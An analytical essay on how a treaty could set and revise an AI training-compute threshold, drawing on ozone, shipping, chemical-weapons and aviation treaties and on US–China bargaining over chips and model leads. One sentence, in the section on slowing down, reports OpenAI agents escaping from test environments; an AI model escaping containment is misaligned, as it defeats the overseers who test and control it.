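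Expert judgement copes best with surprises, and experts could use all of this evidence at once. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers one tool for doing so. It estimates the best scores that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, then checks whether the limits found for older models still hold for newer ones. The old limits held up well on four of six tests, but newer models kept exceeding them in mathematics. A panel could run such a check every few months and lower the threshold when newer models began to exceed the old limits in the abilities it cared about.

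Experts from rival states might disagree, however, and they would depend on developers for evidence. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A company would presumably be even more guarded with a panel that included a rival government's experts.

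Lowering the threshold by a modest default, perhaps threefold a year, and letting a panel speed up or suspend the schedule looks more workable than any of these designs alone. The threshold would still fall if the panel deadlocked. Threefold may well be too slow, but states are more likely to accept it, and a ninefold error after two years is much easier to correct than a hundredfold one.

### What a single rate leaves out

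Even a perfectly measured g would capture only part of algorithmic progress. Most estimates mainly reflect pretraining, because developers publish little about the compute they use afterwards. Epoch AI credits the first reasoning models, which learned by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step, with a gain of about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. At g = 3, the index would have allowed 2.1 years for a change of that size. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* adds that GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Because this kind of progress comes in jumps, an index that follows a smooth curve will be wrong just after each one.

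A training total doesn't include the computation used to run a model, so a developer can keep a model below the threshold and then run it for longer or in many copies at once. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The same chips can therefore support more AI labour without any change in the training figures. Barnett suggests that heavy use may need separate monitoring, but points out that if dangerous results require a lot of computation, they may be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already watch.

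Distillation distorts the index whether or not distilled models are included. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate, which makes sense for studying algorithms but overstates the compute a developer needs to copy an existing capability. Including them would understate the compute needed for new capabilities, because distillation requires a stronger model to copy and does little to reduce the compute needed to go beyond it. A treaty could avoid the choice by counting the stronger model's training compute towards the distilled model's total, as Aguirre proposes, though a developer could evade this rule by hiding the source of the answers its model was trained on.

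These gaps matter more as the threshold falls. Compute explains most of the performance of the very best models, but Mertens and colleagues found that it explains only 32% of the differences in performance among all 809 models in their sample. Most of the rest comes from developers' techniques and the peculiarities of each model. An index that keeps lowering the threshold therefore moves it into a range where compute is a poor guide to capability. Once the threshold has fallen a hundredfold, the treaty will need to supplement it with capability tests much more than it did at the start.

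### Slowing the decline by restricting research

A treaty could also try to reduce g itself by restricting research, as the MIRI draft does. In August 2026, Barnett of MIRI argued that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain development for more than a few months. These would cover work that makes general-purpose models more capable or makes it easier to train one model across scattered sites. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, presumably because nobody can withdraw a method once others have learned it. MIRI would limit its list of approved methods to algorithms that predate the agreement, so that finding a newer one in a monitored run would be evidence of a violation.

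If restrictions on research cut algorithmic progress from tenfold a year to 1.5-fold, the threshold would take about 11 years to fall a hundredfold, instead of two. Nobody knows whether research bans could slow progress that much, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave that question for future work.

A cap on compute might slow algorithmic progress without anyone policing research, but the evidence conflicts. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute each took to develop. Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed half of them. But Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that matter most at scale also take the most compute to find and test. Both may be right, since half of the innovations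 may provide less than half of the benefit. A cap would also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting compute limit, developers might learn to make ever better use of small training runs, which are the hardest to detect under a treaty.

Restricting research also has serious drawbacks. Governments might have to interview researchers regularly about their work as well as keep track of them, and some researchers might move to countries that refused to cooperate. Each state would also have to convince its rivals that it had no secret programme, which might mean opening classified laboratories. Barnett sees one advantage in how few people can advance the frontier, since a government could hardly recruit many of them unnoticed. The public would also lose the benefits of efficiency, including cheaper models and lower electricity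 use. If researchers stopped publishing, the treaty body would lose most of the data it needs to estimate g, and any remaining progress would be happening in secret.

The restrictions would also be useful only for a limited time, because they apply to people. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, interviewing human scientists will reveal much less, and the rate of algorithmic progress may rise sharply. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI research accelerated without extra chips or staff. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability, but fixing g at its historical value in the treaty would assume that no such acceleration will happen.

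## How existing treaties change their technical limits

If the compute needed for a given ability falls at least threefold a year, the treaty needs a quick way to change its threshold. Ordinary amendments are too slow because they usually bind only the states that ratify them, and ratification can take years. Treaties on the ozone layer, shipping, chemical weapons and aviation all let their members change technical limits without ratifying anything new.

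### Ozone: a vote that binds everyone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can change the limit on a listed chemical by an "adjustment". Any member may propose one, and the secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. Members must try for consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the voting developing countries that operate under Article 5 and a majority of the other voting members.

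At first, the two-thirds majority needed to adjust the Montreal Protocol's limits had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the big consumers. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 (text published by UNEP) replaced this condition. The two-thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries that have special terms under the protocol and a majority of the other members. Either group can therefore block an adjustment, but no single country can.

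Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol, as quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, makes adjustments binding on all parties, normally six months after they receive formal notice. A party can opt out of an adjustment only by leaving the protocol.

The London meeting also used the adjustment procedure. Members had planned to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, but decided to end it by 2000. They agreed to this on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). At the same meeting, they added new chemicals to the protocol, which an adjustment cannot do. This amendment had to be ratified, so it took effect only in August 1992 and only for the states that had ratified it.

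An adjustment can be as simple as replacing one number with another. In 1995, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* changed "three point one" to "two point eight" in the formula that caps HCFCs, a group of temporary substitutes for CFCs.

### Shipping: silence counts as agreement

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, used to require two-thirds of a convention's members to accept each amendment in writing. Governments rarely did so, and IMO's *Conventions* records that none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to its 1960 safety convention received enough acceptances to take effect.

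The International Maritime Organization replaced explicit acceptance of technical amendments with tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough members object first. In MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, a committee adopts a technical amendment by a two-thirds vote and sets a period of at least ten months for objections. The amendment is blocked if a third of the members object, or if the objecting members' fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage. If neither group objects, it takes effect six months after the period ends.

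In April 2016, a committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) approved a draft rule requiring large ships to report their fuel use. It adopted the rule that October, and IMO gave members until 1 September 2017 to object. The rule took effect on 1 March 2018, about 22 months after the committee approved the draft. Members used the same procedure to adopt the 0.5% limit on sulphur in ships' fuel in 2008, and applied it from 2020.

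A state that objects in time is not bound by a MARPOL amendment, even if the others accept it. The exemption is of limited use, because the state's ships still have to enter other countries' ports, where inspectors can check them against the amended rules.

### Chemical weapons: one state can delay a change but not stop it

The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what members must declare and what inspectors check. Any member may propose a change to them. Under *Article XV Amendments*, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) evaluates the proposal within 60 days, and its Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved. If any member objects, the conference of all members decides, by a two-thirds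 vote if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change binds every member 180 days after formal notice. An ordinary amendment, by contrast, fails if any member votes against it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules stayed the same from 1997 until 2020, although reports of a group of Soviet nerve agents called Novichoks had circulated for years. In March 2018 somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to the schedules (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019).

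*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how Russia responded with a rival package of five additions, which the Council rejected, largely because one of them did not meet the criteria. Russia then objected to the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one. Both proposals went to the conference, which adopted the Western one and a modified version of the Russian one together in November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal.

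Without the objections, the Western proposal could have taken effect around October 2019. The objections delayed it by about eight months, which gave Russia time to get most of its own list adopted. Even a state without a veto can therefore use an objection to bargain.

The convention also set no deadline for laboratories already working with newly listed chemicals to declare themselves. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set the deadline at 2 October 2020 and noted that members might have to change their national laws. An AI treaty should specify in advance what happens to a training run that is already under way when a lower threshold makes it subject to licensing.

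Two months after the change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent related to the newly listed ones but still not on the schedules. The poisoning was illegal because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. A treaty that relied only on a compute threshold would have no similar rule to cover a dangerous model just below it.

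### Aviation: states may file differences

The Chicago Convention of 1944 puts its technical standards in annexes. Member states and expert bodies propose changes to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Its Council of 36 elected states can adopt them with 24 votes. A new standard takes effect in about three months, or later if the Council decides, unless a majority of the 193 member states (at least 97) disapprove.

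A state that does not want to follow a standard can notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) of a "difference". If the standard has been amended, the state has 60 days from the amendment's adoption to do so. Other states may then refuse to recognise its aircraft's safety certificates if those certificates fall below the minimum standards. The rules for flying over the high seas allow no differences.

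ICAO's environmental committee recommended the first carbon dioxide standard for aeroplanes in February 2016. The Council adopted it in March 2017, and it applied from 1 January 2018.

Opt-outs are tolerable in aviation because most airlines want to fly abroad, and other states can turn their aircraft away. A training run never has to leave the country, so a state that could opt out of the threshold would in effect choose its own. An AI treaty could therefore allow opt-outs on matters such as the format of reports, but not on the threshold.

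| Treaty | Who proposes | Who can block | Can a state opt out? | Example, and time from proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Any member | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | No, except by leaving | End of CFC use by 2000: at least 14 months |
| IMO (MARPOL) | Any member | More than a third of those voting in committee; later, a third of members or half of world tonnage | Yes, by objecting in time | Fuel-use reports: about 22 months from the approved draft |
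| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | More than a third of those voting at the conference; one member can cause delay | No | Novichok agents: about 20 months |
| ICAO | Members and expert bodies | 13 of the 36 Council members; later, a majority of all members | Yes, by filing a difference | Aeroplane CO2 standard: about 23 months |

These are among the quicker procedures in international law, but they would still be slow for AI. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold that was right when a state proposed it would be about four times too high after 14 months and eight times too high after 23. If it falls by a factor of ten each year, the threshold would be about 15 times too high after 14 months and 80 times too high after 23. The treaty body should therefore choose the threshold that will be right when the change takes effect. If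 the process takes 20 months and the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, that threshold is about a sixth of the one that would be right today.

### The case for a number in the text

The main argument for letting a body change the threshold is that it is faster, but states have good reasons to want the number written into the treaty itself.

A parliament that ratifies a treaty with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP consents to that threshold. If an international body can later lower it to 10^22, that body can bring university laboratories under licence without asking the parliament again. In 2006 an American federal appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members on exemptions for a pesticide were not law that courts could enforce. Treating them as law would have raised the question of whether the constitution lets an international body make rules for Americans.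 An AI treaty would probably need an American statute that either adopts later changes automatically or gives a domestic agency the power to adopt them.

Predictability also matters because companies plan data centres years ahead. A developer that builds a data centre for training runs just below the threshold could lose much of its investment if the threshold falls.

States also fear mission creep, in which a body uses its power over technical details to make policy. One example is the dispute over the IMO's Net-Zero Framework, which would charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above set limits. Its supporters planned to bring it in under MARPOL by tacit acceptance. In a March 2026 paper, the United States called tacit acceptance inappropriate for an issue of this size, according to Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission* (2026). By November,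 several delegations were arguing that mandatory payments fall outside the relevant annex, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

The objection has some merit, because a global carbon price is a much bigger step than a reporting rule. However, the states that raised it also opposed the price itself. A government that dislikes a lower AI threshold could likewise object to the procedure, even if the treaty clearly allowed the change.

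The argument from consent is somewhat weaker than it looks, because a fixed threshold permits more capable models as methods improve, and no parliament agreed to that change either.

### Between fixed and free

Most of the available compromises limit either how far the number can move or how long a change can last.

The treaty could state its purpose and duties in the main text and put the threshold in an annex that is easier to amend. If the easier procedure covered only technical changes, states might argue about whether a large reduction qualifies. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this dispute for its schedules of chemicals by using its simplified procedure for every change to them. An AI treaty could do the same for its threshold.

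Parliaments could ratify a range for the threshold, such as 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and let a technical body choose within it. If the threshold started at 10^25 and the body lowered it in step with algorithmic progress, it would probably reach the bottom of the range within one or two years. Lowering it further would require a new ratification. This gives parliaments real influence, but with a narrow range, repeated ratifications would soon take up the time the range was meant to save. The treaty could also cap each year's change, say at a factor of ten, to give developers some warning.

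Emergency powers need a time limit, or they would replace the normal procedure. The MIRI draft limits them to thirty days, but a training run can last several months, so a developer could pause for a month and then carry on. An emergency change would be more useful if it lasted as long as the normal procedure takes, perhaps six months, and if the technical body could not simply renew it.

A treaty could require a larger majority to raise the threshold than to lower it, because the effects of raising it too far are harder to undo. With 20 members, for example, lowering it might take 11 votes and raising it 15. This would partly offset algorithmic progress, which loosens a fixed threshold over time. But it would also make an excessive reduction hard to reverse, and states that expected this might insist on a very high starting number. One remedy would be to let each reduction expire after two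 years unless 15 members confirmed it.

The large powers may refuse to be outvoted in either direction. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major states to demand enough votes to block new rules, because a majority could otherwise write rules aimed at one country's chips or models. They also warn that if every major power has a veto, the most risk-tolerant of them sets the level of risk for all. If vetoes are unavoidable, the most important question is what happens after one is used.

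### What happens when nobody agrees

Suppose two powers, A and B, each have a veto over an AI treaty's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. After a year, A wants to cut the threshold by two-thirds and B wants to keep it. They cannot agree, so the treaty's default applies.

| Default in the treaty | Result | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The old number stays | 10^25 FLOP | B |
| A scheduled cut goes ahead | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | A |
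| The number lapses and no limit applies | Unlicensed training | The state that expects to win a race |
| The number lapses and all large runs stop | No frontier training | The state that loses least from a halt |

The votes are the same in every row, but the default determines which state can get its way by doing nothing. The other state has to offer something in return for a change. Negotiators who focus on voting rights and leave the default to the lawyers may therefore give away more than they realise.

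Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that in October 2025, shortly before the IMO's expected vote on the Net-Zero Framework, the United States asked members to replace tacit with explicit acceptance. Two-thirds of MARPOL's members would then have had to confirm their acceptance in writing. In a treaty with 90 members, 30 governments would have to object publicly to stop an amendment under tacit acceptance, while under explicit acceptance it would fail if 31 simply did not reply.

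The opponents did not need the change, because tacit acceptance begins only after members adopt an amendment, and members voted to postpone adoption for a year. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that they deferred it again on 4 December 2026, although most countries backed the core of the framework. The talks produced a weaker text as the likely basis for further negotiation, and Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that measures planned for 2027 would now come in 2029 at the earliest.

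A favourable default at the last stage is thus of little use if opponents can prevent the first vote. The default schedule of cuts suggested earlier would avoid this, since it needs no vote to continue. Control would then lie with whoever can suspend the schedule. If either A or B could suspend it alone, the effect would be the same as keeping the old threshold. If both had to agree, a schedule based on a wrong estimate could continue for years even if one of them objected. A reasonable compromise would let either power delay one cut for a few months, after which it would go ahead unless both agreed otherwise.

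A default that stops everything is riskier. Aarne and Petrie discuss it as part of their proposal for a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip, which could report on the chip's work or block forbidden computations. Major states would jointly sign the software containing the rules. Each version would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without a current version would shut down. A new threshold could then reach every such chip within months, without relying on each government to apply it.

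A state that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign any update and so disable everyone else's chips. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the signatories, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. With only three signatories, two could still combine against the third. Another fallback would be a permanent set of basic rules that always allowed small computations and perhaps most commercial use, so that a deadlock would stop mainly frontier research. Aarne and Petrie consider this technically very difficult for early versions of the hardware.

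They also consider a ratchet, under which rules could only become looser. A treaty might start by banning nearly all large computations and then exempt those that proved safe. States would not have to fear stricter rules later, but they could not tighten the rules in response to new dangers. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that algorithmic progress could eventually make computations below the original limit dangerous.

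### Limits that no update can change

Even if such chips became standard, a treaty would have to say which chips must carry the processor and how large a cluster of chips without it may be. Aarne and Petrie point out that no software update could enforce these limits on a country that makes its own chips, because the country could produce them without the processor. They conclude that members would have to keep renegotiating the limits, much as they negotiated the first ones. Members would tighten the cluster limit if inspections worked badly or small clusters proved more dangerous than expected, and relax it if the reverse happened.

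Aarne and Petrie are less worried than MIRI about limits becoming outdated. They expect better algorithms to help the largest developers too, and those developers could use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. A treaty might therefore need to govern only the most advanced models at any given time. This argument may hold for cyberattacks, where a defender can find and fix the same flaws an attacker would exploit. It is less convincing for biological weapons, since a better model does not by itself produce vaccines in time.

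The point about renegotiation applies to almost every number in an AI treaty signed today, because existing chips lack the processor. It also limits what an AI treaty can borrow from the Montreal Protocol. Members of the protocol can outvote a country partly because a country that left would face restrictions on trading the controlled chemicals with them. A state with its own chip factories and AI developers would lose less by leaving an AI treaty, so outvoting it on something it seriously opposes may only push it out.

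Regular negotiations would at least keep each disagreement small. If the members met every six months and failed to agree at one meeting, the threshold would be 1.7 times too high by the next meeting with threefold annual progress, or 3.2 times too high with tenfold progress.

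## Bargaining between leading and lagging states

States have to agree on a first threshold before they can revise it every six months. The United States and China would negotiate it from unequal positions, because the United States has far more AI chips, though its best models are only months ahead of China's. A limit in FLOP would therefore burden the two countries differently, and each would judge a proposed limit partly by its effect on the gap between them.

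### A large gap in compute and a small one in models

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis from the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China but leads by only a few months in research and development. Rhodium Group uses a different count in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), comparing the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It expects a ratio of six or seven to one in 2027 unless Washington enforces its export controls much more strictly.

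Smuggling makes any such ratio uncertain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have ended up in China. At about one kilowatt per chip, that is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s.

The capability gap between US and Chinese models may be growing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index about eight months after GPT-5 came out. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

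### What the two governments have said

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they are expected to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

In September the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. Both governments also confirmed a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the White House did not define an incident.

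Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that a human should be involved in any major military operation. This goes further than the November 2024 accord between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and is the starting point for China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), Trump also told NBC that both leaders wanted "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

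None of this limits training. By early December 2026, neither government had announced negotiations on a treaty text. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that both leaders had rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down.

Wider initiatives do not propose a common threshold either. The six countries and ten companies that signed the Paris Call on 9 November promised outside testing "where appropriate", but the agreement sets no common risk limits, according to The Next Web. Neither the United States nor China signed it. Al Jazeera reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants a global framework with independent oversight within a year. The British prime minister's office has announced a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 in 2027, covering human oversight, disclosure and independent checks.

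American officials have shown little support for limits. Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that Bessent's reason depends on what China does, so a Chinese offer might change the American position. The same report describes a secret American system that amounts to licensing the release of frontier models. The system exempts Chinese open models, so American developers already face tighter federal checks in the American market than Chinese ones.

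China's public position is more favourable to talks, but just as vague. In Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. The state broadcaster CCTV was more specific in a post before the September talks. It called on negotiators to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and asked the United States to prove that any rules would bind its own companies, with third-party audits. The Center for American Progress also cites a Chinese proposal for joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This proposal sounds more like a capability trigger than a compute limit.

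### A model of two unequal states

Suppose state A can put 9 × 10^26 FLOP into its largest training run and state B can put in 10^26, which matches Parrack's ratio. Suppose also that B's methods are twice as efficient, because scarcity has taught its developers to economise. The factor of two is only an illustration. If the treaty bans runs above a threshold, each state can reach

effective compute = efficiency × the smaller of its available compute and the threshold

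| Prohibition threshold | Whom it binds | A's effective compute | B's effective compute | Better models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | Nobody | 9 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | A, by a factor of 4.5 |
| 3 × 10^26 | A | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | A, by a factor of 1.5 |
| 10^26 | A | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | B, by a factor of 2 |
| 10^25 | Both | 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | B, by a factor of 2 |

B has better models than A when the limit is below 2 × 10^26 FLOP, despite having a ninth of A's compute, and A has better models when the limit is higher. A state with few chips and efficient methods may therefore want a fairly low FLOP limit. A would prefer a high FLOP limit or a limit based on capability. A capability limit would hold both states to the same level, so B would gain no advantage from its efficiency.

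A's interests are different with a licensing threshold. At 3 × 10^26 FLOP, only A's developers need licences, so B's inspectors visit A's data centres but A's inspectors have no reason to visit B's. At 10^25 FLOP, both states have to admit each other's inspectors. A might therefore want a low threshold for licensing and a high one for prohibition.

B's lead under a low cap might also be short, because A could use its spare chips for research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If B's methods improve threefold a year, A's would improve by a factor of 3^1.9, or about 8. A would then catch up in

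ln(2) ÷ ln(8 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.7 years

B would thus want a limit on research compute as well as on training runs.

If the leading and lagging states cared only about being ahead, they could not agree on any binding cap, because any gain for one would be a loss for the other. They could agree only if both feared the same danger, or if one compensated the other with something besides the threshold.

### Keeping the models that already exist

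A cap that would erase A's lead can preserve it instead if existing models are exempt. Suppose A has already trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and B has trained one with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is equivalent to 10^26 FLOP at A's efficiency. The treaty then bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

If both states have to withdraw their old models, A loses a fivefold lead at once and B moves ahead. If both may keep them, A stays five times ahead, because nobody may train anything as good. B can match A's old model only when its methods have improved enough to do so within the limit. Its new models start at an effective 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so with a yearly efficiency gain of g this takes

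ln(5 × 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^25)) ÷ ln(g) = ln(25) ÷ ln(g) years

The American lead would last 2.9 years if g is 3 and 1.4 years if g is 10. It would last 7.9 years if the treaty also restricted research and cut g to 1.5. On these assumptions, the MIRI draft, which combines both measures, would preserve the lead for years, and China would surely notice. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, expect the draft to end that lead.

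B could catch up sooner by distilling A's exempt model, if A sold access to it. B might also demand that A publish the model's parameters, but that would spread any dangers it poses. An exemption that expired after perhaps 18 months seems a better compromise. A would have time to replace products built on the model, and B would know when its disadvantage would end. An early cut-off date for exemptions would keep A from rushing through several large training runs before signing.

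### Slow down, threaten, or pull further ahead

Parrack argues for slowing down because the American lead in research is less useful than the lead in compute. Suppose the United States had 9 units of compute and China had 1, and China put half of its compute into research while the United States matched that amount. The United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI systems, 17 times as much as China's 0.5. Even with equally good models, it could run far more AI workers and cyber defenders. A slower pace would also give laboratories time to protect their models from theft, and might avoid setbacks such as OpenAI's forced pauses after its agents escaped from test environments.

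The ratio of 17 assumes that the United States matches Chinese research only once. If three competing American laboratories each matched it, the ratio would fall to 15, which hardly affects the argument. The argument weakens more if China pools its compute while American companies cannot, an objection Parrack considers. Five equal companies sharing 9 units would have 1.8 each, against 1 for a single Chinese project, so each would still lead, but by much less.

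Other writers also think the fear of China is exaggerated. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that it is based on a misreading of Beijing's capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold compute advantage and estimates that concrete safety demands would reduce it by only 1 or 2%. But that estimate covers domestic safety rules, and a cap low enough to stop frontier training would reduce the advantage far more. Lifland and colleagues see value in slowing down at home first, but recommend moving to an international arrangement as early as possible.

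*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that puts it permanently in second place. It therefore recommends that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, and offer to drop the threat in exchange for a mutual slowdown. This approach takes China's interests more seriously than simply asking it to stop, and it explains why China might sign a deal that gave it less than it wanted.

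The threat of continued chip controls can get China to sign only if Washington convinces Beijing that the controls will end if it signs and continue if it doesn't. Many American supporters of the controls want to keep them whatever China does, while supporters of chip sales would relax them without a deal. Neither policy would give Beijing a reason to sign.

A third group wants a larger lead before any slowdown. According to Rhodium Group, they argue that the United States can slow down only if controls slow China at the same time. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the strategy as using export controls to restrict China's supply of compute while American investment widens the gap. Rhodium Group has estimated what such controls might achieve by 2030.

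| American policy | Gap if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Trade access to compute for concessions | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

A larger gap would make it easier for the United States to accept a low cap. In the model, the lead changes hands when the cap is twice B's available compute. If A's largest run stays at 9 × 10^26 FLOP, that cap is about 10^26 FLOP with a gap of 17 to 1 and 6 × 10^26 with a gap of 3 to 1. The argument for waiting until the gap grows is therefore coherent, but the result depends heavily on Chinese factories, and developers would keep training more dangerous models in the meantime. China could also wait if it expected the gap to shrink.

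A very large lead might provoke an attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the theory that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, that it would therefore sabotage American projects first, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Each of these steps is open to doubt, but a strategy of pulling far ahead depends on the theory being wrong.

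Some analysts doubt that any agreement would restrain China. In an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department arms control expert sees little willingness in China to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. NIPP, a national security think tank, argues that China benefits if everyone else slows down while it speeds up, and that arms control, which counts and caps weapons, does not suit a general-purpose technology in which rivals compete over chips, energy and talent.

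These objections are stronger against a deal that rests on promises than against one based on counting chips, since chips are among the inputs that NIPP considers decisive. China also has reasons for distrust. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor to Beijing recalls telling a counterpart how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart answered that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

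### Unequal navies

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits on capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3.

Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage, or 367,500 tons, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomats' cables and knew that it would settle for 60%. Japan accepted 60% because it could not afford to match American shipbuilding and because it got a promise in return that made its own waters safer. The United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific possessions, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong.

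Here too, the powers disagreed over existing ships. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans wanted to count as unfinished and scrap. Japan kept the ship, but to offset this, the United States completed two more of its own and Britain built two new ones.

A similar treaty for AI could limit each country's total stock of chips. At a ratio of 5 to 3, if the United States stayed at 9 units, China could grow from 1 unit to 5.4. If China's methods were twice as efficient, it would have the equivalent of 10.8 units and overtake the United States. On those assumptions, the United States would refuse any ratio closer than 2 to 1, and China would refuse to make 9 to 1 permanent. That leaves a wide range of possible ratios, but the two states would struggle to agree on the efficiency factor because each would want to hide how efficient its methods were.

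The naval limits did not last. Many Japanese officers saw the ratio as a humiliation, and navies competed instead in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan demanded parity, gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934 and left the system when the treaty expired at the end of 1936. This supports Salib's point about permanent second place. A weaker state may accept an unequal limit while it expects to lose an open race, but it has less reason to once it thinks it can compete. An AI treaty could allow for this by narrowing the ratio on a schedule, say from 6 to 1 down to 4 to 1 over five years, provided inspections had gone well.

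### What the two sides could trade

Chips are the most obvious thing for the United States to offer. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, so as to hold the American advantage at a fixed level. Quantity matters as well. The article cites reported Chinese orders for more than 2 million H200s, an NVIDIA chip about as fast as the H100. Running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, that many chips would perform

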